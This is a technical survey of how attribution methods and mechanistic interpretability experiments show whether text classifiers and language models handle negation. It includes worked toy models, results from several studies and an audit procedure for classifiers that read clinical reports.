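In the subtraction task, an LSTM reads a sequence of numbers, two of which are in a separate channel, and must subtract the second of those two from the first. The first number's attribution should therefore rise as its value rises, the second's should fall as its value rises, and the other numbers should get zero attribution. Arras and colleagues trained 50 networks that solved the task almost perfectly and tested each on 2,500 sequences. The table shows averages for four of the methods.

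| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Part of all attribution that falls on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100% | −100% | 100% |
| Gradient × input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |
| LRP, all to the signal | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| LRP, equal split | 7.7% | −28.9% | 42.3% |

An LSTM controls the flow of information by multiplying a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. The LRP rule that succeeded assigns all the credit for this product to the signal. A rule that split the credit equally between the signal and the gate failed badly, so the result supports one version of LRP rather than LRP in general.

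Occlusion was almost perfect when the task was to add the two numbers, but it failed on subtraction. Arras and colleagues think it failed because the networks had always seen two relevant numbers in training and reacted unpredictably when one was missing. Deleting "suicidal" from a denial could cause a similar problem. However, the subtraction task does not show which method treats negation best, because the second number lowers the result by its own value regardless of the first, so there is no interaction to divide between them.

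Arras and colleagues next tested attribution methods on an LSTM that sorts film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They removed up to three words per sentence, starting with the highest attributions, and measured the loss of accuracy on a scale where random removal scores 0 and removal guided by occlusion scores 100. The successful version of LRP scored 97 and gradient × input scored 66, so they used that version of LRP to examine negation.

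They combined negation cues with 50 words that the LSTM confidently classified as positive. For 213 phrases of the "not good" type that the LSTM labelled negative, they computed attributions towards the negative class. The cue averaged +2.5 and the positive word −1.4. The positive word still counted against the negative label, even though the model had labelled these phrases correctly. Someone who looked only at that word's score might wrongly think that the negation had failed. The pattern was the same in phrases with an intensifier, such as "not very good", where the cue averaged +2.74, the intensifier −0.34 and the positive word −2.00.

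The averages cover only phrases that the model labelled negative, and only five negation cues. Arras and colleagues started with 39 cues and kept the eight that the model classified as neutral in isolation, which sensibly removed cues with an obvious sentiment of their own. With these eight, the model labelled 60% of the phrases negative, 26% neutral and 14% positive. They then kept only the cues that produced a negative label at least 40% of the time, which were "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor". "Not" was not among them, so "not good" stands for phrases like "never good" and "nobody good". Because there is no matching attribution for "good" alone towards the negative class, the −1.4 cannot show how much of the word's effect the negation removed.

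This model failed on negated criticism. When Arras and colleagues put cues before negative words, as in "not bad", the model labelled 81% of the phrases negative, 18% very negative and only 1% neutral. They left these phrases out of the attribution analysis because the model had not detected the negation, so there are no heatmaps for them. In the 18%, however, the cue seems to have made a negative word worse, which points to the same mistake as in the commercial sentiment services. Attributions could have helped to show how often the model ignored the cue and how often it treated it as further criticism.

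Arras and colleagues examined one failure of this kind in a full sentence, "it never fails to engage us", which the LSTM classified as negative. The heatmap showed that "fails" strongly supported that label and indicated that the model had not taken "never" into account. When they tested shorter versions, the model labelled "engages us" positive and "never engages us" negative, so it could use "never" in some contexts. They suggest that the strong sentiment of "fails" overshadowed "never" in the full sentence.

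The heatmap located the problem, but comparing the variants makes the diagnosis convincing. Without "never engages us", one could not tell whether the model had learned the word at all. Such failures can also be irregular. In a second example, the model labelled "neither a must-see film" negative but "never a must-see film" very positive. These examples are single sentences tested on one network, and the labels alone do not show whether "never" lowered the score slightly or not at all.

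### A small rise in attribution to the cue

A heatmap of one text may show little about negation, but a change in attribution after retraining might show more. Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) tried this in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning* with CheXagent, a model that matches chest X-rays to descriptions. When asked for images with no pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the model often retrieved images that showed one.

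They fine-tuned its text component in two ways on 230 images. The first method taught it to match each image with its own description and not with the others in the batch. The second also paired each image and description with a pair that had the opposite finding, so that the model had to distinguish "effusion" from "no effusion". On 70 test images, half of them with an effusion, retrieval accuracy for negated descriptions rose by about 10% with the first method and nearly 15% with the second. Accuracy for positive descriptions fell slightly.

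Vu and Sheshappanavar also used a gradient-based method to measure the relative attribution to the negation token. It was 0.107 in the original model, 0.112 after the first training method and 0.127 after the second. They conclude that the original model was insensitive to negation and that training with opposites made "no" more influential.

The numbers are not enough to support that conclusion. They appear to come from a single description, with no measure of how much they vary between descriptions or training runs. They rise in the same order as retrieval accuracy, but three numbers would fall in a given order by chance one time in six. The original model's 0.107 for "no" also may not be low. If relative attribution means a token's share of the total, the average in an eight-token description would be 0.125, which is not much higher.

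The toy model gives a rough idea of the size of the change. For values of c between 0 and −8, integrated gradients give the cue a fraction −c/8 of the total attribution, ignoring signs. When this fraction is 0.107, the share of effect retained is 0.79, and when it is 0.127, the share is 0.75. These are not estimates for CheXagent, because a real description has other words that take some of the attribution, but they show that a rise of this size could accompany almost no improvement in handling negation. Vu and Sheshappanavar report the cue's attribution but not the corresponding change in "effusion", so the rise could also come from a model that had learned to react to "no" anywhere.

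The retrieval results are better evidence than the attributions that the training helped, even with only 70 images and one medical condition. The attributions would be informative if they were computed for "effusion" as well as "no", in affirmed and negated versions of all 99 descriptions used in the retrieval test, and if the fine-tuning were repeated several times to measure how much they vary by chance.

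## Attribution to word pairs, and how far attributions can be trusted

Single-word attributions have to divide the effect of a negation between the cue and the keyword. A developer can avoid the division by measuring the effect of the pair. This takes four texts: one with both words, one with only the keyword, one with only the cue and one with neither. The pairwise interaction is

f(both) − f(keyword only) − f(cue only) + f(neither)

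where f is the classifier's score. In the toy model, 4k + ckn, the four scores are 4 + c, 4, 0 and 0, so the interaction is exactly c. For the additive classifier 4k − 4n, which deducts 4 points wherever a cue appears, the interaction is 0.

Suppose a classifier gives a score, before the sigmoid, of 3.0 to "the patient reports suicidal thoughts", 2.6 to "the patient denies suicidal thoughts", −1.0 to "the patient reports leg pain" and −1.4 to "the patient denies leg pain". "Denies" lowers the score by 0.4 in both cases, so the interaction is 2.6 − 3.0 + 1.4 − 1.0 = 0, and the classifier has not connected the negation to the keyword. The share of effect retained is 0.9, which wrongly suggests that the negation worked slightly. The interaction should be calculated from scores rather than probabilities, because the sigmoid can create an interaction where the scores have none. With probabilities,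 the same four texts give an interaction of about 0.05.

In a longer text, the interaction between two words also depends on which other words are present. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which averages the interaction over every possible set of other words. The Banzhaf index gives each set equal weight, while the Shapley interaction index gives equal weight to each size of set. Both equal c in the toy model. As with Shapley values, a long text has too many sets to try, so methods for real networks need an approach that takes less computation.

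### Three methods for neural networks

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition, a method for scoring phrases in LSTMs. An LSTM reads a text word by word and updates a running state. The method splits this state into a part that comes only from a chosen phrase and a part that involves any other word. At each step, it rewrites the new signal and the gates that update the state as sums of contributions, then multiplies the sums out. A product goes to the phrase's part only if no other word contributed to it. After the last word, the method computes the phrase's score from the phrase's part.

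Murdoch and colleagues isolate the effect of a negation by subtracting the scores of "not" and "bad" from the score of the whole phrase "not bad". The difference is the interaction between the words. They calculated it for negated phrases of fewer than ten words from the SST training data, which has human labels for phrases as well as sentences. The interactions in favourable phrases such as "isn't a bad film" were clearly separate from those in unfavourable ones such as "isn't very interesting". Both groups lay at the outer edges of the range for all short phrases. When they estimated the interactions by leaving words out instead, the two groups overlapped around zero.

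This is good evidence that the LSTM had learned some kind of reversal, at least for phrases from its training data, but it doesn't show that the reversal was strong enough to change a phrase's overall sentiment. If "bad" contributes −3 and its interaction with "not" contributes +1, the interaction has the right sign but "not bad" still scores −2. That could partly explain why the LSTM that Arras and colleagues studied labelled almost all such phrases negative, although it was also a different network. The scores are also inexact. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that contextual decomposition only approximates a nonlinear network, and that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions adds further error.

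Integrated Hessians, from Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, can be used on transformers. The method applies integrated gradients twice. The first pass gives the keyword's attribution, and the second measures how much the cue contributed to that attribution. For inputs i and j, the result is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

In the toy model, the second derivative is c everywhere and αβ averages 1/4, so the method gives c/4 for the cue's effect on the keyword and c/4 for the keyword's effect on the cue. Together these are half of the interaction. The other half is split between what Janizek and colleagues call the main effects, which are 4 + c/4 for the keyword and c/4 for the cue. With c = −4, the cue therefore gets a main effect of −1, even though it does nothing on its own.

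Janizek and colleagues compared two sentiment classifiers on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, labelled it positive with 98.2% confidence, and a simpler convolutional network labelled it negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad".

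A positive interaction between two negative words can have causes other than negation. Janizek and colleagues also found positive interactions among the adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful movie", because each extra negative word lowers the score less once it is very low. A classifier that treats both "not" and "bad" as criticism could show the same interaction between them. For DistilBERT, the positive label makes that explanation unlikely, so the label and the interaction together are more convincing evidence of negation than the interaction alone.

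Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, assign values to groups of words taken from a sentence's parse tree. For each group, their method measures how steeply the classifier's score changes when all the words in the group move together, and averages this slope along the path from the baseline to the text. It then takes absolute values and rescales them to add up to 1. A phrase's final value is the sum of these rescaled values for the phrase and all the groups inside it.

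In the toy model, the slope for the pair is (4 + c)/√2, which measures the joint effect of the two words rather than their interaction. The table compares the methods on four small classifiers. The Integrated Hessians column adds both directions.

| Classifier | Four-text interaction | Integrated Hessians | Directional gradient of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cue: 4k | 0 | 0 | 2.83 |
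| Deducts 4 for any cue: 4k − 4n | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancels the keyword: 4k − 4kn | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Reverses the keyword: 4k − 8kn | −8 | −4 | −2.83 |

The directional gradient does not distinguish a classifier that cancels the keyword from one that reacts to any cue. Rescaling does not help, because it assigns half of the total to the keyword, half to the cue and nothing to the pair for both classifiers.

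Sikdar and colleagues require that adding words to a group never lowers its value, because they assume that collaboration can only be beneficial. This assumption fits negation poorly, since one word can undo the effect of another. They apply the method to XLNet and BERT classifiers and illustrate it with sentences such as "Cheeseburger was not at all that", in which the negation makes the review negative. The evidence consists of individual examples, which don't show how often the method detects or misses negations.

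### Groups of adjacent words in SHAP

SHAP's partition explainer saves computation by arranging a text in a tree. It joins adjacent tokens into short phrases, then joins those into longer ones until they cover the whole text. It then divides the score between the two main branches, divides each branch's share between its own branches, and so on down to the tokens.

In the toy model, the keyword still gets 4 + c/2 and the cue c/2, wherever they are in the tree. The grouping matters when the software displays a phrase as one unit. If "denies suicidal" is one group, its value is 4 + c, or 0 when the negation cancels the keyword. The display correctly shows that the phrase adds nothing, but it doesn't show whether the classifier cancelled "suicidal" or never used it. If a long list separates the two words into different groups, the keyword's group gets 2 instead of 0 despite the cancellation,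 which could look like partial blindness.

Developers can also choose the groups themselves, using a tool called *CafGa* built by Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025). Participants in their user study rated its explanations as more useful than those from the partition explainer. Useful explanations aren't necessarily faithful, but putting a cue such as "no longer" into one group makes sense for both purposes.

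### Interactions in long reports

Newer methods estimate interactions in texts of several hundred words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) masks many different sets of words, records the scores and fits a simpler function with only the most influential words and combinations. The method assumes that few combinations matter, and can fail when many do. In a two-word text, its estimated coefficient for the pair is the four-text interaction divided by 4.

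The running example for SPEX is "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods give positive attributions to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the double negative as a unit. Although "fails" is a negative word, by the logic of occlusion it contributes positively, because removing it leaves "never to impress", which sounds more negative than the original.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 words. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when several words interact, smaller groups of the same words usually do too, a pattern that decision trees learn easily. They therefore train a set of trees to predict the model's scores on masked text and read the interactions from the trees. Their film reviews have 256 to 512 words, and for the shortest ones their formula gives 4,096 to 16,384 runs, depending on the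 setting.

ProxySHAP, from Thies and colleagues, also uses trees and can handle thousands of inputs. It had lower error than ProxySPEX and an older regression method across 54 datasets. An optional correction for the trees' mistakes can make the estimates worse, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts. These benchmarks measure how accurately software estimates interactions in general, and none tests whether it can find negations in reports.

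One SPEX case study describes an error that looks like negation blindness but may have another cause. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model had to say whether "You should not pull the lever" is true, and wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a strong interaction among both mentions of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that the model was following the familiar version of the puzzle. Alternatively, the model may have missed the "not". Asking it about "You should pull the lever" as well would help to separate the two explanations.

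Attention weights take less compute than these methods, but they are not a substitute for them. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found only weak and inconsistent correlations between attention weights and Shapley interaction values in a preliminary look at selected sentences. A strong attention link from "suicidal" to "denies" is therefore weak evidence of how the pair affects the score.

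### The choice of baseline

Interaction methods inherit the baseline problem from integrated gradients. Murdoch and colleagues needed extended experiments and advice from the method's creators to get reasonable values from integrated gradients on their LSTM. They chose a row of full stops as the baseline, but numerical problems still made about 6% of the Yelp reviews unusable.

Janizek and colleagues address the difficulty by averaging over several baselines from the training data. This makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary text, but it also changes what is measured. If a baseline already contains "denies", the cue does not change along the path and its interaction with the keyword is 0. If half the baselines contain the cue and, independently, a tenth contain the keyword, the −2 in the table for a cancelled keyword shrinks to −0.9, even though the classifier is the same. A developer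 studying negation should therefore prefer a baseline that contains neither word, and report which one they used.

### Unnatural inputs and tests of faithfulness

Deleting or masking words creates unnatural texts. Sikdar and colleagues object to this both in rival attribution methods and in the usual test of faithfulness, which deletes the highest-scoring words and measures how much the prediction changes. Their claim that their own method avoids the problem is hard to accept, because its path from baseline to text passes through blends of word vectors that match no real words.

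One way to address the gaps left by deleted words is to retrain the model on text with words removed, so that such gaps become normal input. Sikdar and colleagues object that this tests a different model from the one being explained. For negation, a simpler solution is to use fluent sentences instead of deletions, like the four about suicidal thoughts and leg pain.

Kang and colleagues instead measure faithfulness by masking random sets of words and checking how well an explanation predicts the resulting scores. They use R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP's R² fell below 0 in the earlier SPEX experiments.

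Negation alone can produce a poor result on this test. In the toy model with c = −8, the Shapley values are 0 for the keyword and −4 for the cue. They add up to the exact score of the negated text. Used as weights, however, they predict 0 for the text with only the keyword, which scores 4, and −4 for the text with only the cue, which scores 0. Their R² is 0, and even the best single-word weights reach only 0.5. Defenders of Shapley values can fairly reply that the values are meant only to divide up one score, but a developer who asks what would happen without "denies" needs a prediction of a different score.

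Janizek and colleagues ran two further checks on Integrated Hessians. The interactions in a trained network did not correlate with those in a network with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels, so they reflect what the network learned. On simulated data with known interactions, the method ranked the interactions within single predictions almost perfectly when they were products of two inputs (a correlation of 0.99). When they were the larger or smaller of two inputs, the correlation fell to 0.31, slightly above the 0.27 for the Shapley interaction index. The toy model computes negation as a product, but a real network may not, so the method may rank its interactions less accurately.

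### Disagreement and rewording

Different attribution methods can give opposite signs to the same word. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition rates "my favorite" as strongly positive, while four other methods rate "favorite" as negative or neutral. Murdoch and colleagues count this against the other methods. Their criticism is fair if the goal is to measure what "favorite" contributes on its own, but the word helps to express disappointment in this sentence, so a method that measures its effect in context could reasonably give it a negative value. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, as their defenders often say, but this defense only helps if developers state what they want to measure before they see the heatmap.

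Rewording a text can also change its attributions while barely changing the prediction. DistilBERT was 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" is negative and 99.84% confident about "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", but each adjective got less attribution in the longer phrase. Janizek and colleagues consider this sensible, since nearly the same total attribution must be divided among more words.

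The same thing can happen with a negation cue. Suppose a report says "no longer suicidal", and the words "no longer" cancel the keyword only when both are present. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the −4 among three words instead of two, so the keyword gets 2.67 instead of the 2 it gets with a one-word cue, although the score is 0 in both cases. With Shapley values, treating "no longer" as one unit restores the 2. The theory allows this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the units that share the credit need not be the raw inputs. With integrated gradients, grouping only adds up the attributions of "no" and "longer", so the keyword's attribution stays at 2.67.

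Retraining can change attributions too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs carry overlapping information. "Suicidal" and "ideation" often appear together, so two equally accurate classifiers might rely on different ones. If they do, faithful rankings for the two classifiers will differ. An unstable ranking is not always caused by a flaw in the attribution method, but a finding about one trained copy may still not hold for the next.

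### What attributions can imply about behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each input gets the attribution it would get alone.

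The proof fixes how a model responds to small changes in one input, for example by making the output rise with it. It then alters the model between that small range and the baseline to give the input any desired attribution. A model whose output rises with the input can therefore have the same attribution as one whose output falls. The attribution alone cannot distinguish them, so no test based on it is guaranteed to beat random guessing across all such models.

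The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously, whereas a word is either present or absent. Replacing "has" with "denies" is also not a slight change. The same ambiguity still occurs with words, as two small classifiers illustrate:

- 4k − 8kn raises the score for an affirmed keyword and lowers it for a negated one.
- −4n ignores the keyword and deducts 4 points for any cue.

Both classifiers give a negated text a score of −4, and for both, integrated gradients and Shapley values attribute 0 to the keyword and −4 to the cue. A heatmap of that text alone therefore cannot show which classifier produced it. Running the classifiers on the affirmed text distinguishes them, because the first gives it 4 and the second gives it 0.

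The theorem covers all possible models, so its conclusion may not apply to trained ones, which may be much simpler. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and tested it on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test text, so it remains unknown how often attributions mislead about negation in trained classifiers.

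They recommend defining the question precisely and running the model repeatedly to answer it. This can take a lot of computation. In one of their examples, checking whether a model is sensitive to any of ten inputs takes about 20,000 runs. Negation is much easier to test because the developer already knows which words to change.

### An audit procedure

These results suggest an order of work in which the classifier's scores establish whether it is negation-blind, and attributions help to explain why.

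1. **Score minimal pairs and controls.** For each keyword, write an affirmed text, a negated text, a text without the keyword and a text in which the cue negates something harmless. Use several cues and sentence structures. If the classifier scores denials almost as high as affirmations, it is negation-blind whatever a heatmap looks like.

2. **Compute attributions for both members of each pair.** Keep the method, baseline and word groups the same. With Shapley values, treat a cue of several words as one unit. Look at how far the keyword's attribution falls from the affirmed text to the negated one. If it barely falls, that supports a finding of blindness from the first step. If the scores and the attributions conflict, trust the scores.

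3. **Calculate the interaction.** The texts from the first step already supply the four scores. A value near 0 means that the classifier is not combining the cue with the keyword. A value that cancels the keyword's own effect means that it is. For long reports, a method such as ProxySPEX can suggest which distant cues and keywords interact, and rewritten texts can then confirm it.

4. **Delete the cue in real reports.** Where this leaves a broken sentence, replace "denies" with "reports". Then delete the whole clause as well, because a score that barely moves has two possible causes. Suppose a report with a denial scores 2.8, and changing "denies" to "reports" gives 2.9. If deleting the clause lowers the score to −0.5, the denied keyword was adding 3.3 points and the classifier was ignoring the negation. If the score stays at 2.7, something else in the report made it high risk, and the search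 should move there.

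## Experiments on how models process "not"

When a classifier scores "denies suicidal thoughts" almost as high as "has suicidal thoughts", the network may never have combined "denies" with "suicidal", or it may have combined them correctly and some other process then outweighed the result. The scores look the same either way, so researchers distinguish the two cases by changing the numbers inside a network while it runs and measuring how the output changes.

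*How Language Models Process Negation*, by Zhejian Zhou and colleagues (2026), reports the most detailed experiments of this kind on negation. The experiments used language models that predict the next word, so the results apply to classifiers only indirectly.

### Wrong answers from scores that move the right way

Zhou and colleagues collected 162 factual questions, half written by hand and half generated by GPT-4, and put each into four templates. This gave 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same text with "indeed" in place of "not". Each pair came with one word that fits the positive prompt ("frog") and one that fits the negated prompt ("dog"). A model was right if it scored the fitting word higher than the other, so guessing would be right half the time.

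Six open models of roughly 7 billion parameters were right on 91.8% to 96.5% of the positive prompts but only 45.2% to 57.6% of the negated ones. Yet adding "not" moved the scores towards the right answer in 95.1% to 97.8% of the pairs. It usually reduced the lead of words like "frog" over words like "dog", but often not enough to reverse it, as with model A in the earlier comparison.

The figure of over 95% counts any shift in the right direction, however small, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhou and colleagues ruled out chance by repeating the calculation 500 times per model with random answer words, which never produced as large an average shift. But "not" might only make a model less certain, which would shrink the lead of "frog" in nearly every pair without the model processing the meaning of "not an amphibian".

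The accuracy figures may also slightly understate the models' ability. Most animals are not amphibians, so a model that handled the prompt correctly might spread its scores over many words and give "dog" only a modest one. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of several right and several wrong answers, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 52.8% and 64.2%, still far below the accuracy on positive prompts.

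### Disabling the later attention

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between words. Zhou and colleagues disabled it in a given layer by letting the current token, where the model makes its prediction, draw only on itself and on the first token, a marker that carries no meaning. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that cruder methods, such as setting a component's output to zero, can push a network into states that never occur naturally and make the results misleading. Zhou and colleagues' method should disturb the models less, because they already place 64% to 80% of their attention on those two tokens.

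Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a chosen layer through the last, and tried every starting layer. The table shows the best result for each model. The final column shows the net reduction in errors, calculated from their figures.

| Model | Accuracy on negated prompts | With later attention disabled | Disabled from layer | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 | 35% |
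| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 | 18% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 | 19% |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 | 33% |
| Mistral | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 | 38% |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 | 32% |

These gains are better evidence than the shifts in score. If "not" only made the models less certain, "frog" would still score slightly higher than "dog", and removing later layers would not reverse this. The models also weren't just defaulting to common words, since accuracy on the positive prompts stayed close to normal. The earlier layers must therefore contain some usable information about the negation, and the later attention must counteract it. Zhou and colleagues call the responsible attention heads "shortcut heads" because they promote words that often occur with the negated word, as "frog" does with "amphibian".

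The gains are probably somewhat too high, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer on the same prompts they used to report the result. Part of each gain may therefore be luck. With 162 separate questions, chance alone can move an accuracy near 50% by about 4 points. That could explain a good part of Qwen2.5's 8-point gain, but not Llama 3.1's 17-point gain.

Most of the errors also remained. Llama 3.1 still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so a process that outweighs the negation explains only part of its failure. Zhou and colleagues point out that their intervention disabled every later attention module, whether or not it was helpful, and that a more selective one might remove more errors.

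An accuracy near 50% could mean that a model is guessing, or that it favours the positive answer but sometimes overrides that tendency. Saved copies of OLMo 2 from different stages of training support the second explanation. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training, then recovered and levelled off, whereas a model that only guessed would have stayed near 50%. The model seems to have learned which words go together before it learned to override those associations, which fits the idea that networks learn simple patterns first.

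### Following "not" through the layers

To find out which layers carry the negation, researchers use activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one internal vector copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied vector was enough to carry the difference between the prompts.

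Zhou and colleagues copied attention outputs from the positive run into the negated run, a few layers at a time, and recorded how often the model's preference flipped to the positive answer. They also disabled attention in the same small groups of layers. In Llama 3.1, both methods indicated that attention around layer 14 is necessary for handling the negation. Disabling attention around layer 17 improved accuracy, and disabling it in much later layers changed little. Mistral showed a similar pattern.

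Information about "not" reaches the negated word much earlier. By layer 4, a simple classifier could distinguish positive from negated prompts almost perfectly using the vector at "amphibian". However, the positive prompts have "indeed" where the negated ones have "not", so the classifier only had to detect which of the two words had come before.

The layers that handle negation vary by model and task, so finding them in a particular classifier requires testing that classifier. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) used 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and traced negation mainly to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of a small GPT-2 model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) studied sentiment and found that the first layers registered whether a word was positive or negative largely regardless of context, while negation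 took effect mainly in layers 8 to 11 of 12.

### Building a new concept or suppressing the old one

A model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in two ways, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression and construction. In suppression, the model starts from animals in general and makes amphibians less likely. In construction, it first forms a representation of "not an amphibian", which then promotes words such as "dog".

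They looked for both using the logit lens. A language model multiplies its last vector by a matrix to give every word in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies that matrix to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the words with the highest and lowest scores. For "not gas", the attention output in the middle layers raised the score of "solid", and for "not located near the ocean" it raised the score of "inland". For "not in Europe", it lowered the scores of "Europeans" and "european".

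A second language model then judged whether the words were related to the negated concept. Signs of construction appeared in over 80% of the prompts and signs of suppression in over 30%. Both were most common at layer 14, where the other experiments had located the negation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both methods and rely more on construction.

The evidence that construction happens is fairly good, but the two percentages are a poor measure of which method matters more. A single related word among the ten highest-scoring words in any of nine layers was enough to count, and Zhou and colleagues report no comparable count for positive prompts. Some matches were also loose. For "not biodegradable", they instructed the judging model to accept "commercial" and "remaining" as evidence. Low-scoring words are often hard to interpret, so suppression would be harder to detect even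 if it were as strong as construction.

They also searched for construction in the layers after attention, using sparse autoencoders, which split a vector into a small number of features that people can sometimes interpret. In Llama 3.1, one such feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe" after a request for operating systems that are not open source. But they found such interpretable features in only 8 of the 20 prompts they checked by hand.

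A risk classifier never has to output an alternative to "suicidal", so suppression would be enough for it. However, these experiments provide weaker evidence for suppression than for the other method.

### A correction that is too weak

Yoon and colleagues also examined the internal processing of four of the models that had repeated their answers to negated questions, and they emphasise suppression more. When the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", it reduced the attention that connects "Spain" to the answer, and certain neurons promoted other cities. Those neurons tended to promote the same few cities whatever the original answer was, so the model could fail when the city they promoted most was the one it had to avoid.

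The same changes occurred when Gemma repeated "Madrid", but they were smaller. In one attention head, the share of attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it did not. Yoon and colleagues then doubled the effect of the negation on 256 selected neurons for 606 questions on which Gemma had repeated its answer. The repetition rate fell from 100% to 58.6%. In the other three models, strengthening the selected heads and neurons together left repetition rates of 54% to 67%. Equally large changes to randomly chosen components had a much smaller effect.

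Both studies find that failing models respond to the negation internally, but they explain the failure differently. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to a competing process in later layers, while Yoon and colleagues think the correction is too weak. The two explanations are compatible, since a correction is weak only relative to what it has to overcome. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation. It studied instructions not to produce a certain word and found that the word's probability rose in late layers, where failures diverged from successes.

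Yoon and colleagues found evidence against a simple version of the idea that "not" is outweighed. If failures happen because the original answer has unusually strong support, the attention connecting "Spain" to "Madrid" should contribute more in the cases that fail. They found no sign of this in any of the four models, and in the smallest, the contribution was lower in the failures. The support might come from elsewhere in the network, but they did not find it.

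The models also differed. Yoon and colleagues calculated the average change that negation makes to the vector at the end of the prompt, then subtracted it. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, this raised the rate at which the original answer returned from 4.6% to 41.8%. At the layer they used to compare strengths, it raised the rate from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 and left it unchanged at about 20% in Llama 3.1. A single "negation direction" that one can add or remove therefore describes Gemma well but Llama poorly.

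### What BERT's vectors contain

Most fine-tuned text classifiers use encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which process each word using the text on both sides of it. Researchers have mainly studied negation in these encoders with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a fact about a sentence from the model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

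In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili used a probe to predict from the vector of one random word whether "not" occurred elsewhere in the sentence. The probe was right 72% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the same distance from "not", it was about 3 points more accurate for words inside the scope of the negation than for words outside it. This suggests that the vectors reflect scope, at least slightly.

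A control experiment weakens that conclusion. When the probe had to detect "house", "often", "big" or "wrote" instead of "not", it did about as well, and again did better with words from the same clause, by 1 to 5.5 points. The encoder may therefore only record which words share a clause, as Kletz and colleagues acknowledge. That could still help a classifier with "no fracture, but severe bleeding", because the negation ends at the clause boundary.

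Zhao and Bethard (2020) found a similar pattern in attention, according to *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021). Even before fine-tuning, some attention heads in BERT linked the words in a negation's scope to the cue, and they did so more after fine-tuning on a task that required finding the scope. Models trained this way can find the scope very well. *NegBERT* (2019) reports an F1 of 92.4% at marking which words a cue negates in a standard collection of Sherlock Holmes stories.

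How well an encoder appears to handle negation depends on the test. In *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) used five methods to test BERT on words such as "any", which need a negation or something like it ("Sue doesn't have any cats"). BERT's success varied widely between methods. Detecting "not" in a vector with a probe is therefore not enough to show that a classifier will interpret negated sentences correctly.

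### Classifiers that learned to use negation

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied how a simpler trained classifier uses negation. The classifier was a recurrent network, related to the LSTM, trained on Yelp reviews. Positive and negative words moved the network's state back and forth along a line that represented its estimate of the review's sentiment so far. "Not" pushed the state off this line, into a region where positive words such as "great" counted less or counted against the review, and negative words such as "awful" counted in its favour.

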